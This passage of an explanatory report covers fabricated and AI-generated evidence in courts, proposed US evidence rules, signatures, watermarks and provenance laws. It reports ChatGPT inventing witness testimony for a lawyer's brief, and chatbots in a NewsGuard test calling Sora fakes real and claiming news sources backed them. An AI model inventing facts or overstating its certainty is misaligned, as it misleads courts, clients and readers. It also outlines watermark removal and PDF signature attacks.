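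Some federal judges share the New York majority's concern. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, from July 2026, prosecutors had used home security footage that had gaps, the longest more than 22 minutes, and did not show the moment when a car ran over the victim. The court refused to rehear the case, but a dissenting judge wrote that advances in AI called for stricter standards. The gaps needed an explanation, and were a reason for caution, even if nobody had used AI.

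### Testimony that ChatGPT invented

False evidence can also reach a court through carelessness. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, filed a brief that described testimony from police and other witnesses who did not exist. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". One invented detail was that the gunman wore dark trousers and a white shirt.

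In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. He called it an honest mistake, while the justices said he lacked remorse and concern for his client. They punished him for failing to check the brief, so they did not need to find that he had meant to deceive them.

The Mendones plaintiffs had offered their videos as evidence, whereas Aarons had misdescribed evidence already in the trial record. Anyone could check his brief against that record, much as Scott Shambaugh could check the invented quotations in Ars Technica against his own writing. Aarons's client was most at risk, because he was serving a life sentence and depended on the appeal. A public defender has since taken over the case.

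### What federal judges reported

Published decisions are a poor guide to how often such disputes arise, because trial judges settle many of them without a written opinion. For this reason, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026 for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. It received 931 responses, a 45% response rate.

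Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording in their court as a deepfake, while 914 said that none had and two did not answer. Ten of the 15 had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the district and magistrate judges who had seen a challenge had seen them only in civil cases.

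Even this small count includes some doubtful cases. Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the court files. In one case, the judge did not decide the dispute on its merits because an expert report arrived late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip from a video already in evidence, which is not a deepfake. The third was *Hernandez*, and the fourth file had no record of a dispute.

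The judges were divided about whether to change the rules on authenticity. Among judges who had not encountered a challenge, 55% of those who answered favoured an amendment, compared with 5 of the 15 who had encountered one. Experience may have convinced some judges that the existing rules work, but with only 15 people in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Experience with such challenges made a clearer difference to what judges required of the challenger. Among judges who had not faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking further. Of the 17 judges who described actual challenges, only 8 had required a showing. (Two of the 17 had skipped the earlier question about whether they had faced a challenge.) Judges may be stricter in principle than in practice, or some of the real disputes may have been easy to resolve. Most judges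 who would require a showing wanted modest support, such as an affidavit or a reason beyond speculation, and only 3% of those who described their requirement mentioned expert evidence.

The survey asked judges about challenges to evidence, so it can't show how many forgeries reach federal courts. A judge who admitted a fake without objection would have reported no challenge, while a false claim that a genuine recording was fake would have counted as one. The researchers defined a deepfake as an inauthentic image, video or audio recording, so a forged contract or bank statement would not have counted. Judges may have differed over whether a screenshot of a text message was an image.

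The survey did not include state judges, who may see more of the problem. *Mendones*, *Amyda* and *M.S.* all came from state courts, which also handle most divorces and protective orders. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse, and that a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time". This is a prediction, but judges must act quickly on such requests, and the accused may not be there to object. Judge Erica Yew of California told the same reporters that she believed fabricated evidence was much more common than public reports suggested, and that she knew of no central place where courts could record it.

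## Proposed rules on who must prove that evidence is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges apply a low standard to disputed evidence, deciding only whether a reasonable jury could find an item genuine. Testimony from someone who recognises the voice in a call or the people in a video is usually enough. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records, need no witness.

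Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering whether this is still adequate. In April 2026 its reporter, Daniel Capra, presented the latest draft of a new rule, 901(c). It would apply when a party says that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence, and would move part of the decision from the jury to the judge.

### How the draft would work

Suppose Whitlock's employer sues her and offers the forged email thread as evidence. Whitlock would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of the thread. Telling the judge that anyone can fake an email would not be enough. If she had nothing more, the ordinary test would apply.

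If she made that showing, her employer would have to persuade the judge that the emails were more likely than not genuine, the standard called preponderance of the evidence. According to the note accompanying the draft, a witness who recognises the item will not ordinarily be enough at this point. Capra therefore expects that the draft would have changed the result in *Burnley*, where a witness had identified the defendant's voice. That assumes the defendant could have produced some evidence of forgery.

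Whitlock could still tell the jury that the emails were fake, even if the judge had found them genuine. In the minutes attached to his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, compares this to a disputed confession. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the confession, and the defendant can still argue to the jury that the police coerced it.

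Whitlock would also have to tell the other parties before trial that she planned to offer evidence of fabrication, so they had time to respond. Capra rejected a fixed deadline such as 30 days because signs of forgery can emerge at any time. The judge could also excuse late notice. The Justice Department expects judges to do this routinely for criminal defendants because judges are reluctant to make defendants reveal their trial strategy. Prosecutors might then have to stop a trial to find an expert.

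### A message that is 40% likely to be genuine

Suppose the judge hears both sides and thinks there is a 40% chance that the emails are genuine. Today she may admit them, because a reasonable juror could look at the same evidence and put the chance above 50%. Under the draft, once Whitlock has made her showing, the judge must go by her own estimate and exclude the emails.

Suppose courts face 100 disputed messages, each with a 40% chance of being genuine. Today juries could see all of them, and on average 60 would be forged. Under the draft's higher standard, judges would exclude all 100, including about 40 genuine ones. If jurors can assess such messages as well as judges can, this would lose a lot of useful evidence, because a doubtful message can still help when other evidence points the same way. But if jurors would believe nearly all of the messages, excluding them prevents more mistakes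 than it causes.

### Whether jurors will adjust

Ed Cheng's argument against a new rule relies on jurors learning to assess whether evidence is genuine. He points out that jurors already overrate eyewitnesses, and that people think they can spot liars from their demeanour when they can't. Courts generally handle both problems without special rules of evidence, using cross-examination, expert witnesses and occasionally a warning to the jury. Cheng thinks the same methods can deal with deepfakes.

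The comparison with eyewitnesses supports Cheng's argument less than he suggests. They have testified for as long as there have been trials, yet by his own account jurors still trust them too much. Jurors may adjust to deepfakes faster because they see fakes online, but Cheng gives no evidence of how long this will take. Capra argues that a judge's inquiry would be useful even after jurors had adjusted, because general distrust doesn't help them tell a genuine recording from a forged one.

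Capra's argument depends on judges being better than jurors at this task, and he argues that they will gain experience because they see many cases. But experience is most useful when people learn of their mistakes, and a judge who admits a convincing forgery may never find out. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming article by three scholars at Florida State University, who argue that the federal rules are based on the assumption that judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If that assumption is false, giving judges more of the decision won't solve the problem.

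The draft rule is easier to justify when nobody can tell by looking whether an exhibit is fake. In *Mendones*, Judge Kolakowski suspected that four more exhibits were fabricated but had no money or expertise to test them. Under a rule like the draft, if the defendants had offered enough evidence of fabrication, the plaintiffs would have had to prove the exhibits genuine or lose the use of them.

Other scholars have proposed giving judges even more control. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, has argued that the judge alone should decide whether disputed audiovisual evidence is genuine, and that jurors should have to accept the judge's decision. This would stop lawyers from reviving a failed deepfake claim in front of the jury, but it would make a judge's mistake harder to correct.

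Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor who works on AI and evidence, proposed a different test. In an early version, the opponent had to show that an item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The judge would then admit it only if its value as proof outweighed the prejudice it might cause. Whitlock would have had more to prove at the start than under the committee's draft, and the judge would have had more discretion over the result. Grossman has since warned that judges are "in a battle unarmed" (Wilbur, 2026, *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*). She and Grimm also asked the committee for a deepfake rule in public comments on another proposal.

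### What the opponent would have to show

Under the draft, the opponent must present evidence of fabrication, but the best forgeries may leave none. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Justice Department at the committee's May meeting, asked how anyone could meet this requirement if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that the evidence might come from the item's origin on a particular device or its place among other genuine items.

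Looking for records that contradict the evidence is more promising than examining the pixels, because detectors often fail on documents. Whitlock could show that her employer's mail server had no copy of the emails, or that the supplier's sales manager was on a plane when he supposedly replied. But she would need access to those records before trial, and the person accusing her might control them.

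Furman thought the showing might be fairly easy to make, since a defendant could swear that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient, and that a bare claim of a deepfake would not be enough. The committee did not settle whether a sworn denial would be sufficient. Accepting one would let a guilty person willing to commit perjury force the other side to meet the higher standard, but if it isn't enough, the rule doesn't help an innocent person whose only evidence is her own memory. The draft would be much clearer if its note addressed this.

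### Why the definition includes text

The draft's definition of generative AI covers systems that create "images, video, audio, text, and other digital content", so a fabricated contract, bank statement or chat log could fall under the rule. Capra confirmed this when a Justice Department official asked about a signature forged with ChatGPT.

The restriction to generative AI is harder to defend. Delfino recommended it so that parties could not use the rule to challenge evidence made with ordinary tools, such as a filter that sharpens security footage or software that transcribes speech. Capra adds that fakes made without generative AI are easier to detect. This may be true of video, but someone with a PDF editor can change the name on a genuine bank statement just as an AI agent can, and the edited page may look equally real.

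The bank says the account on Whitlock's statement does not exist, which is excellent evidence of forgery but doesn't show that AI was involved. If the judge required proof that AI was used, her employer could still rely on the ordinary low standard for admitting evidence. The jury would hear from the bank and probably reject the statement, but an opponent with weaker evidence of forgery might not persuade them.

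Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fakery, which would make a definition of generative AI unnecessary. Capra was reluctant because this would disturb settled law on matters such as authenticating social media posts. The Justice Department was preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who hear disputes over government benefits, to ask whether it matters to them how a fake was made. For documents, Furman's broader version makes more sense, because a claimant's forged medical report does the other party the same harm whether it was made with AI or Microsoft Word.

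### Stopping the argument that nothing can be believed

The draft applies to one item at a time, so it doesn't directly prevent a lawyer from telling jurors that they can no longer trust any recording. Its note relies on the existing powers that judges used in *Peterson* and *Lee*. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when its risk of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value, and judges can control what lawyers argue.

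Suppose Whitlock's colleague, who did take bribes, stood trial. The judge could bar his lawyer from showing jurors how quickly AI can produce a bank statement unless something linked the demonstration to the statement in the case. The judge could also stop the lawyer from claiming in closing argument that AI had made the genuine statement. The colleague could still testify that the statement was forged, and the jury would have to decide whether he was lying.

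Judges already have these powers, so the note would mainly encourage them to act. Some judges may need that encouragement. In *Martinez*, the judge left the defendant free to tell the jury that the wiretap recordings were fabricated, which Capra considers "a less than ideal result".

### Who could afford a dispute

Suppose an employee sues for $4,000 in unpaid wages and relies on screenshots of messages from her manager. The company hires an examiner, who reports signs that AI fabricated them. Under the present test, her own testimony that she received the messages would normally be enough for the jury to consider them. Under the draft, she would also have to persuade the judge that the messages are genuine, and might need an examiner of her own. If the examiner cost $5,000, she would be better off dropping the claim.

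The draft note doubts witnesses because people can honestly mistake a cloned voice for a real one. That reason does not fit the employee's situation well, since she knows whether she received the messages on her phone or made them up. If the judge excludes the messages, it is largely because the judge doesn't believe her, and courts normally let the jury decide whether to believe a witness. An exception for people who took part in the conversation would protect her, but it would also help a forger who is willing to lie under oath.

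In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) worries that the party that holds a file's history will win. A large company usually has server logs, backups and staff who can explain them, whereas an employee may have had only a phone that she has since replaced. Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, warned that the rule might encourage deepfake claims and make the government routinely pay for experts.

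The opponent's initial burden protects poorer parties from empty accusations. If the manager only said that the screenshots might be fake, the employee would not have to hire an expert to respond. She would be better off than under a rule that made every proponent disprove forgery, which the dissenters feared after *Matter of M.S.* A court-appointed examiner could help when one side can't afford its own, but the draft doesn't provide for one.

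### Why the committee has waited

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee declined to release the draft for public comment. Furman reported that courts had dealt with few deepfakes, and cited the survey of federal judges. The committee planned to keep improving the wording so that it would have a rule ready if courts needed one.

The members disagreed about whether to wait. One said courts had long dealt with forged signatures and presenting fake evidence was already a crime. Another thought it would be a mistake not to prepare for fakes that people were already making every day. The federal public defender wanted to publish the draft, while the Justice Department opposed it. They may have disagreed partly because prosecutors regularly rely on recordings, so the rule would affect their evidence most. But the draft would also protect the government in a case that worried one member, where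 a defendant surprises prosecutors with a fake video of a cooperating witness.

Federal rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. Another year's delay makes December 2029 the earliest realistic date. Capra thought public comments would give the committee useful information even if it later dropped the rule. One member objected that the committee normally publishes a proposal only when it is ready to change the law.

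The committee chose to hear from experts first. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the AI rules are necessary and how to make them workable. The committee planned to hear from technical experts, and from civil and criminal lawyers who could say how often fakes came up in court. That month, OpenAI warned that courts might have no reliable way to spot AI deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

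By November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Shelving the draft would leave Rule 901's low standard in place. Judges could still demand a reason before investigating a deepfake claim, as most surveyed judges said they would, but they would have no clear authority to exclude the 40% message.

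### When a party admits using AI

The committee's other AI proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that its proponent acknowledges is AI-generated. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through facial recognition software and offers the match in court without knowing how the software works. The dispute is over whether the match is correct, since everyone accepts that the software produced it.

Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. Under the May 2026 revision, the proponent would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

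Courts sometimes confuse authenticity with reliability even when no AI is involved. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, discusses a court that relied on an earlier opinion that required proof that Google Earth was accurate before its images could be admitted. A screenshot can be an authentic Google Earth image even if the map is wrong, just as a facial recognition report can be authentic even if it identifies the wrong person.

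Both proposals could apply in the same case. If Whitlock offered the jury a detector's score as proof that the emails were fake, without calling an expert, Rule 707 would probably apply to the score. At the earlier hearing on whether to admit the emails, the judge could consider the score more freely, because most rules of evidence don't bind judges on preliminary questions. The judge would still need to know how often the detector flagged genuine emails as fake.

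Rule 707 has advanced further through the rulemaking process than the deepfake draft but has also stalled. The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought its original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad. The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 and sent it to the autumn symposium along with Rule 901(c).

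### Guidance and duties outside the federal courts

Canada has relied on existing law. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system storing it was working properly, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026). This offers little protection against forgery, because a phone that works properly can still store a fake message. When the article appeared in October, no Canadian civil court had published a ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, and the known criminal cases mostly involved people calling genuine evidence fake.

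That month the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidance for judges, which isn't binding and creates no new law. Under the guidance, as under the American draft, pointing out that AI could have made a piece of evidence isn't enough to challenge it, according to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Unexplained edits, a missing original, gaps in a file's history or a motive to fabricate it could all support a challenge. The guidance also warns that storage records may show that nobody changed a file after saving it, but can't show that its contents were true to begin with.

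Under the guidance, judges should treat authenticity, reliability and weight as separate questions, with no higher standard of proof for suspect items. A judge could therefore admit the 40% message but give it little weight. This should work well when the judge also decides the facts. In a jury trial, it again depends on jurors giving a doubtful item no more credit than it deserves.

The guidance also covers witness statements that AI helps to write and a person then adopts, which neither American draft clearly addresses. It advises judges to ask whether the witness reviewed the text and can separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote. A statement can be authentic, in that the witness really signed it, and still contain details that a chatbot invented.

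Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November. An earlier consultation asked parties to acknowledge their use of generative AI in creating evidence, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*. Such a duty would help honest parties disclose harmless uses, but someone who has forged a bank statement is unlikely to comply. The duty might still make it easier to punish them later.

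American states can act without waiting for the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, although many model their rules of evidence on the federal ones. The committee notes work on deepfake evidence in New York, California and Texas. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have given judges a short list of questions to ask about suspect evidence, including where it came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and whether anything corroborates it.

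Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, already requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer can ask a client for the original file or check a bank statement with the bank, which often costs much less than having experts dispute the evidence in court. But a judge would still need a rule for handling a message that is 40% likely to be genuine. The duty also wouldn't have applied to the Mendones plaintiffs, who had no lawyer.

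## Tests of signatures, watermarks and other records of origin

A judge who thinks a disputed message is 40% likely to be genuine would find it easier to decide if the message came with an unforgeable record of its origin. A digital signature comes closest to such a record, but many disputed documents don't have one.

### How a digital signature works

Suppose Dana Whitlock's bank signs every statement it issues. The bank creates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. To sign a statement, its software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing a single digit in the statement would produce a completely different hash. The software combines the hash with the private key to make a signature, which it attaches to the file.

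RSA, a widely used type of signature, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the statement's hash is 4. The bank raises 4 to the power of 7, gets 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Whitlock's employer raises 16 to the power of 3, gets 4,096, and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash of the file, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered a payment, the hash of the file might be 9, which would not match the remainder.

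Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the toy private key. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of about 600 digits, far beyond what anyone has publicly factored.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the file and that the signed content hasn't changed since. The employer also has to know whose key it is. This usually comes from a certificate in which a company that checks identities vouches that the key belongs to the bank. A forger can create his own keys and sign a fake statement with them, and the signature will be valid. Only the name on the certificate will be wrong, so the employer has to check the name as well as the green tick.

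Even a signature in the right name doesn't show that the content is true. The bank's software would sign a statement with a wrong balance, and a corrupt employee might get it to sign one for an invented account. If the supplier's sales manager signed a letter falsely claiming to have bribed Whitlock, the signature would prove only that he had made the claim.

A forger can also leave the signature out. As with unsigned recordings, how suspicious that looks depends on how many genuine statements carry one.

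### Weaknesses in some current cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics could let a forger calculate the bank's private key and sign as the bank. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the effect on document signatures is unknown. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether the flaws affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which secures Bitcoin's signatures. Many signatures on files and websites use it too.

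The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. New signature schemes can have flaws too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

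A bank that switched to a sound scheme would protect its new statements but not its old ones. If someone could calculate the old key, they could forge backdated statements with valid signatures, and genuine old statements would lose their value as proof.

### Signed PDFs, emails and timestamps

PDF files can carry a signature, but the format also lets people add material after signing. This is often legitimate, for example when a second person signs a contract. PDF viewers must distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones, and many have failed to do so. In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed they could change what readers saw in a signed PDF without triggering a warning in 21 of 22 desktop viewers. In 2021 they reported another family of attacks, in which the attacker prepares a document before the victim signs it. These worked on 16 of 29 viewers.

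The attacks exploited the file format and the viewers, so stronger cryptography would not have stopped them. They also require a genuinely signed file, so they are better suited to altering a contract than to inventing a bank statement from scratch. Keeping software up to date and asking the signer for a fresh copy both help.

Email has a more common kind of signature, called DKIM, which most large providers add automatically. The sender's mail server signs the message, and the recipient's server checks the signature against a public key published under the sender's internet domain. A genuine email from the supplier's sales manager would normally carry the supplier's signature, and the forged thread wouldn't. But a screenshot or printout of a genuine email wouldn't carry it either, so Whitlock's employer would have to find the original message on its own server.

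DKIM also identifies the mail server rather than the person who sent the email. If somebody else sent an email from the sales manager's unlocked computer, its signature would still be valid. Personal email signatures come closer to identifying the writer, but they can only show who had the key.

A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The owner sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the file, so it can't verify its contents. An agent could forge an email in December, date it to March and get a valid timestamp, but the timestamp would show the December date. Timestamps are therefore most useful to people who collect them before a dispute begins. A firm that timestamped its mail archive every night could show that particular messages existed in March, before anyone had accused Whitlock. Timestamps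 made with secure cryptography could also preserve trust in the bank's old statements by showing that they existed before anyone could have calculated the bank's key.

### Content Credentials on cameras and platforms

Content Credentials combine these techniques. A camera or editing program records facts about a file, such as the device, the time and whether AI generated it, then signs this record together with a hash of the file. The next program can add its own signed entry, so a reader can follow the edits back to the original.

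In 2023, Leica began selling a camera that attaches credentials to its pictures. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to every picture from the phone's own camera app. AI companies instead attach them to identify output as synthetic. According to TechNewsWorld, OpenAI said that every video from its generator Sora contained C2PA metadata and a visible watermark, and that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora.

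In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III could give a valid credential to an image from another camera. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued. That was the right response, but photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their credentials.

Credentials often disappear when people share a file, because many platforms make their own copy of an upload and discard the metadata. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. A test of one video can't establish how often each platform warns viewers, but it shows that a video can have valid credentials when it is generated and still reach viewers without a warning.

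Screenshots also lose the metadata. A picture without a credential may therefore be fake, taken on an older phone, or forwarded through WhatsApp.

### Watermarks and the Sora test

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Some watermarks are visible, like the Sora logo that moved around each video, and others are patterns that only software can find.

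Visible watermarks are easy to remove. For *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, 404 Media tested three websites that offered to remove the Sora 2 logo, and all three did it in seconds. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, told the publication that this was predictable.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots identify AI-generated videos when asked about them. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes the test. NewsGuard's analysts used Sora to make 20 videos promoting claims known to be false. They showed each video to three chatbots, with and without Sora's logo, and asked both whether it was real and whether AI had generated it. This gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify the videos as AI-generated.

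| Chatbot | Logo removed | Logo present |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots seem to have relied heavily on the logo. Even with the logo present, Grok described one video as a segment from "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Gemini both said news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. An OpenAI representative told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests.

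The failure rates include answers in which a chatbot declined to judge, which is much less harmful than labeling a fake as real. The test also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that labeled every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show how often these chatbots would wrongly label a real recording as fake.

Invisible watermarks did better in a much smaller test. Google adds one called SynthID to its images, and Gemini can check for it. NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini still identified all five. But Gemini could check only for Google's watermark, so this method could not detect content made with Sora.

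Watermarks help only when the forger uses a tool that adds them and the reader has a tool that finds them. A forger can run an openly available model on his own computer with the watermark switched off, or change a bank statement in an ordinary PDF editor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are forged, half of the forgeries come from tools that add watermarks, and 60% of those watermarks survive. The reader finds 30 forgeries. The other 970 files still contain 70 forgeries, so a file without a watermark has about a 7% chance of being forged, compared with 10% before the check.

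A watermark doesn't prove deception. Someone who cleans up a genuine photograph with an AI tool may add a watermark without realising it, and an opponent could then use it to dismiss the picture.

### Why short texts are hard to mark

One way to watermark text is to make the model slightly favour certain words, which a checker that knows the list can then count. Suppose half of the words in ordinary writing are on the list, and the watermark raises that to 65%. In a 200-word letter, the checker would find about 130 listed words instead of 100, and fewer than one ordinary letter in 50,000 would have at least that many. In a 25-word message, it would find about 16 instead of 12 or 13, and roughly one ordinary message in nine would have at least that many.

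A threat or a message that breaches a no-contact order can easily fit into 25 words. A bank statement is hard to watermark even when it is longer, because most of its content is names, dates and amounts, and a model can't replace an account number with one that carries the watermark better. Software can still add signed metadata to the file, but a forger can remove it.

### What the law requires

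Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

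The law covers text, which many earlier discussions of deepfakes left out. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the marking duty can also cover what AI agents produce, if people can see or hear the result, and existing documents that an AI system has altered. It therefore seems to apply to Whitlock's forged statement. The guidelines exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words or brief sequences of numbers. An agent that edits a statement may change little more than a word or a number, but the finished page is for people to read, so the provider would probably still have to mark it.

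A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU's transparency rules. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the code generally asks for at least two marking techniques, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so one technique is enough, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need a watermark. A short threatening email could therefore comply with the code without having any mark.

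By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. IPTC also says no existing solution meets all four of the law's standards: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a file to each AI company's checker, but the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checkers work together.

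Signatories' terms and conditions also have to ban users from removing metadata. This is unlikely to deter somebody who is already committing blackmail.

The law separately requires organisations that use AI to label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. But its definition of these users, which IPTC quotes, excludes "personal non-professional activity". Someone with a private grudge against Whitlock might therefore not have to label anything under Article 50, although other laws would still forbid fraud and blackmail.

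Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, according to Conventus Law's review of the Commission's draft guidelines. This puts pressure on whoever releases a system but does little about a user in another country who changes their own copy.

California's law is narrower. Its AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000, which rewrote much of it, took effect on 30 September. The new version requires companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as this is technically feasible, and to offer a free tool that reads it. The act, as published by CalMatters (2026), lists fraud and extortion among its reasons but doesn't require disclosures in text. It would therefore cover a picture of a bank statement from an image generator but not a forged email thread.

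Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains two of the larger changes to the state's AI transparency act. The act used to apply only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and now applies to any system publicly accessible in the state. Companies also no longer have to offer users a visible label. The act does not cover minor edits such as cropping and sharpening, which should protect some genuine photographs from a misleading mark.

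Amendments from 2025 to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* address stripped credentials. From 1 January 2027, the act requires large platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. They must show users the data instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin a year later. If platforms comply, a test like The Washington Post's should have a very different result in 2027. But these rules won't help Whitlock much if the forger emails the files straight to her employer. Only state authorities can enforce the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so she couldn't sue an AI company under it for leaving out a disclosure.

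Both laws help people identify AI output from companies that comply, but the absence of a mark doesn't show that a document is genuine. Checking with the bank is a much better way to verify a bank statement.

### Asking the issuer

Whitlock's employer may not be able to get an answer from the bank, because banks generally keep their customers' affairs confidential, but Whitlock can ask about herself. If the bank confirms in writing that it has no such account in her name, and her employer checks the letter with the bank, the forged statement is discredited. Her guilty colleague would have to either refuse permission for the same check or let the bank confirm his payments. Refusal alone doesn't prove guilt, since many honest people would object to their employer looking at their bank account.

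The employer has to find the bank's contact details for itself, because a phone number on a forged statement may lead to the forger, who could answer with an AI voice. Bank confirmations were forged before AI too. Auditors of the Italian food company Parmalat relied on a letter confirming almost €4 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist. The bank disowned the letter in 2003.

A safer method is to get the record directly from the issuer, so that the person who benefits from it never handles the file. With a customer's permission, a lender can connect to the bank's systems and download the transactions. American lenders can also get a borrower's tax transcript from the Internal Revenue Service. The banks' own records would have exposed the forged loan packages in the study by Ren and colleagues, because they would have named a different account holder. This method works even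 if the forgery looks perfect and its numbers are all consistent.

Records obtained directly from the issuer can still mislead. A borrower can move a friend's money into an account for a month to make the balance look healthy, and a dishonest employer can confirm a salary it doesn't pay. Asking the issuer also fails when the issuer is the suspect, as in the Derbyshire police case.

### Examining the phone

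Private messages usually have no issuer that can confirm they are real. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the messaging company can't read them, so it can't confirm what they said. A phone company may be able to confirm that one number sent a text to another at a certain time, but that rarely shows what the text said.

The best evidence is then the phone itself. A screenshot is only a picture of a conversation, whereas the phone stores each message in a database with details such as its time, sender and place in the sequence. Lars Daniel's check of a screenshot against the phone therefore works, and an examiner can extend it to other devices on the same account.

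A missing message is stronger evidence of forgery when it is missing from the phone that supposedly took the screenshot than when it is missing from the other person's phone. If an employee says she took a screenshot on her current phone last week, and neither the phone nor its backups contain any trace of the conversation, the screenshot is probably fake. If the message is missing from her manager's phone, he may have deleted it, or the phone may have removed it automatically along with other old messages. A deletion sometimes leaves a gap in the message sequence, but not always.

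A matching database entry is strong evidence that the phone sent or received the message, but not of who typed it. For example, a partner who knew the passcode could have sent it. Examiners can sometimes narrow down who typed it by checking when somebody unlocked the phone and where it was at the time.

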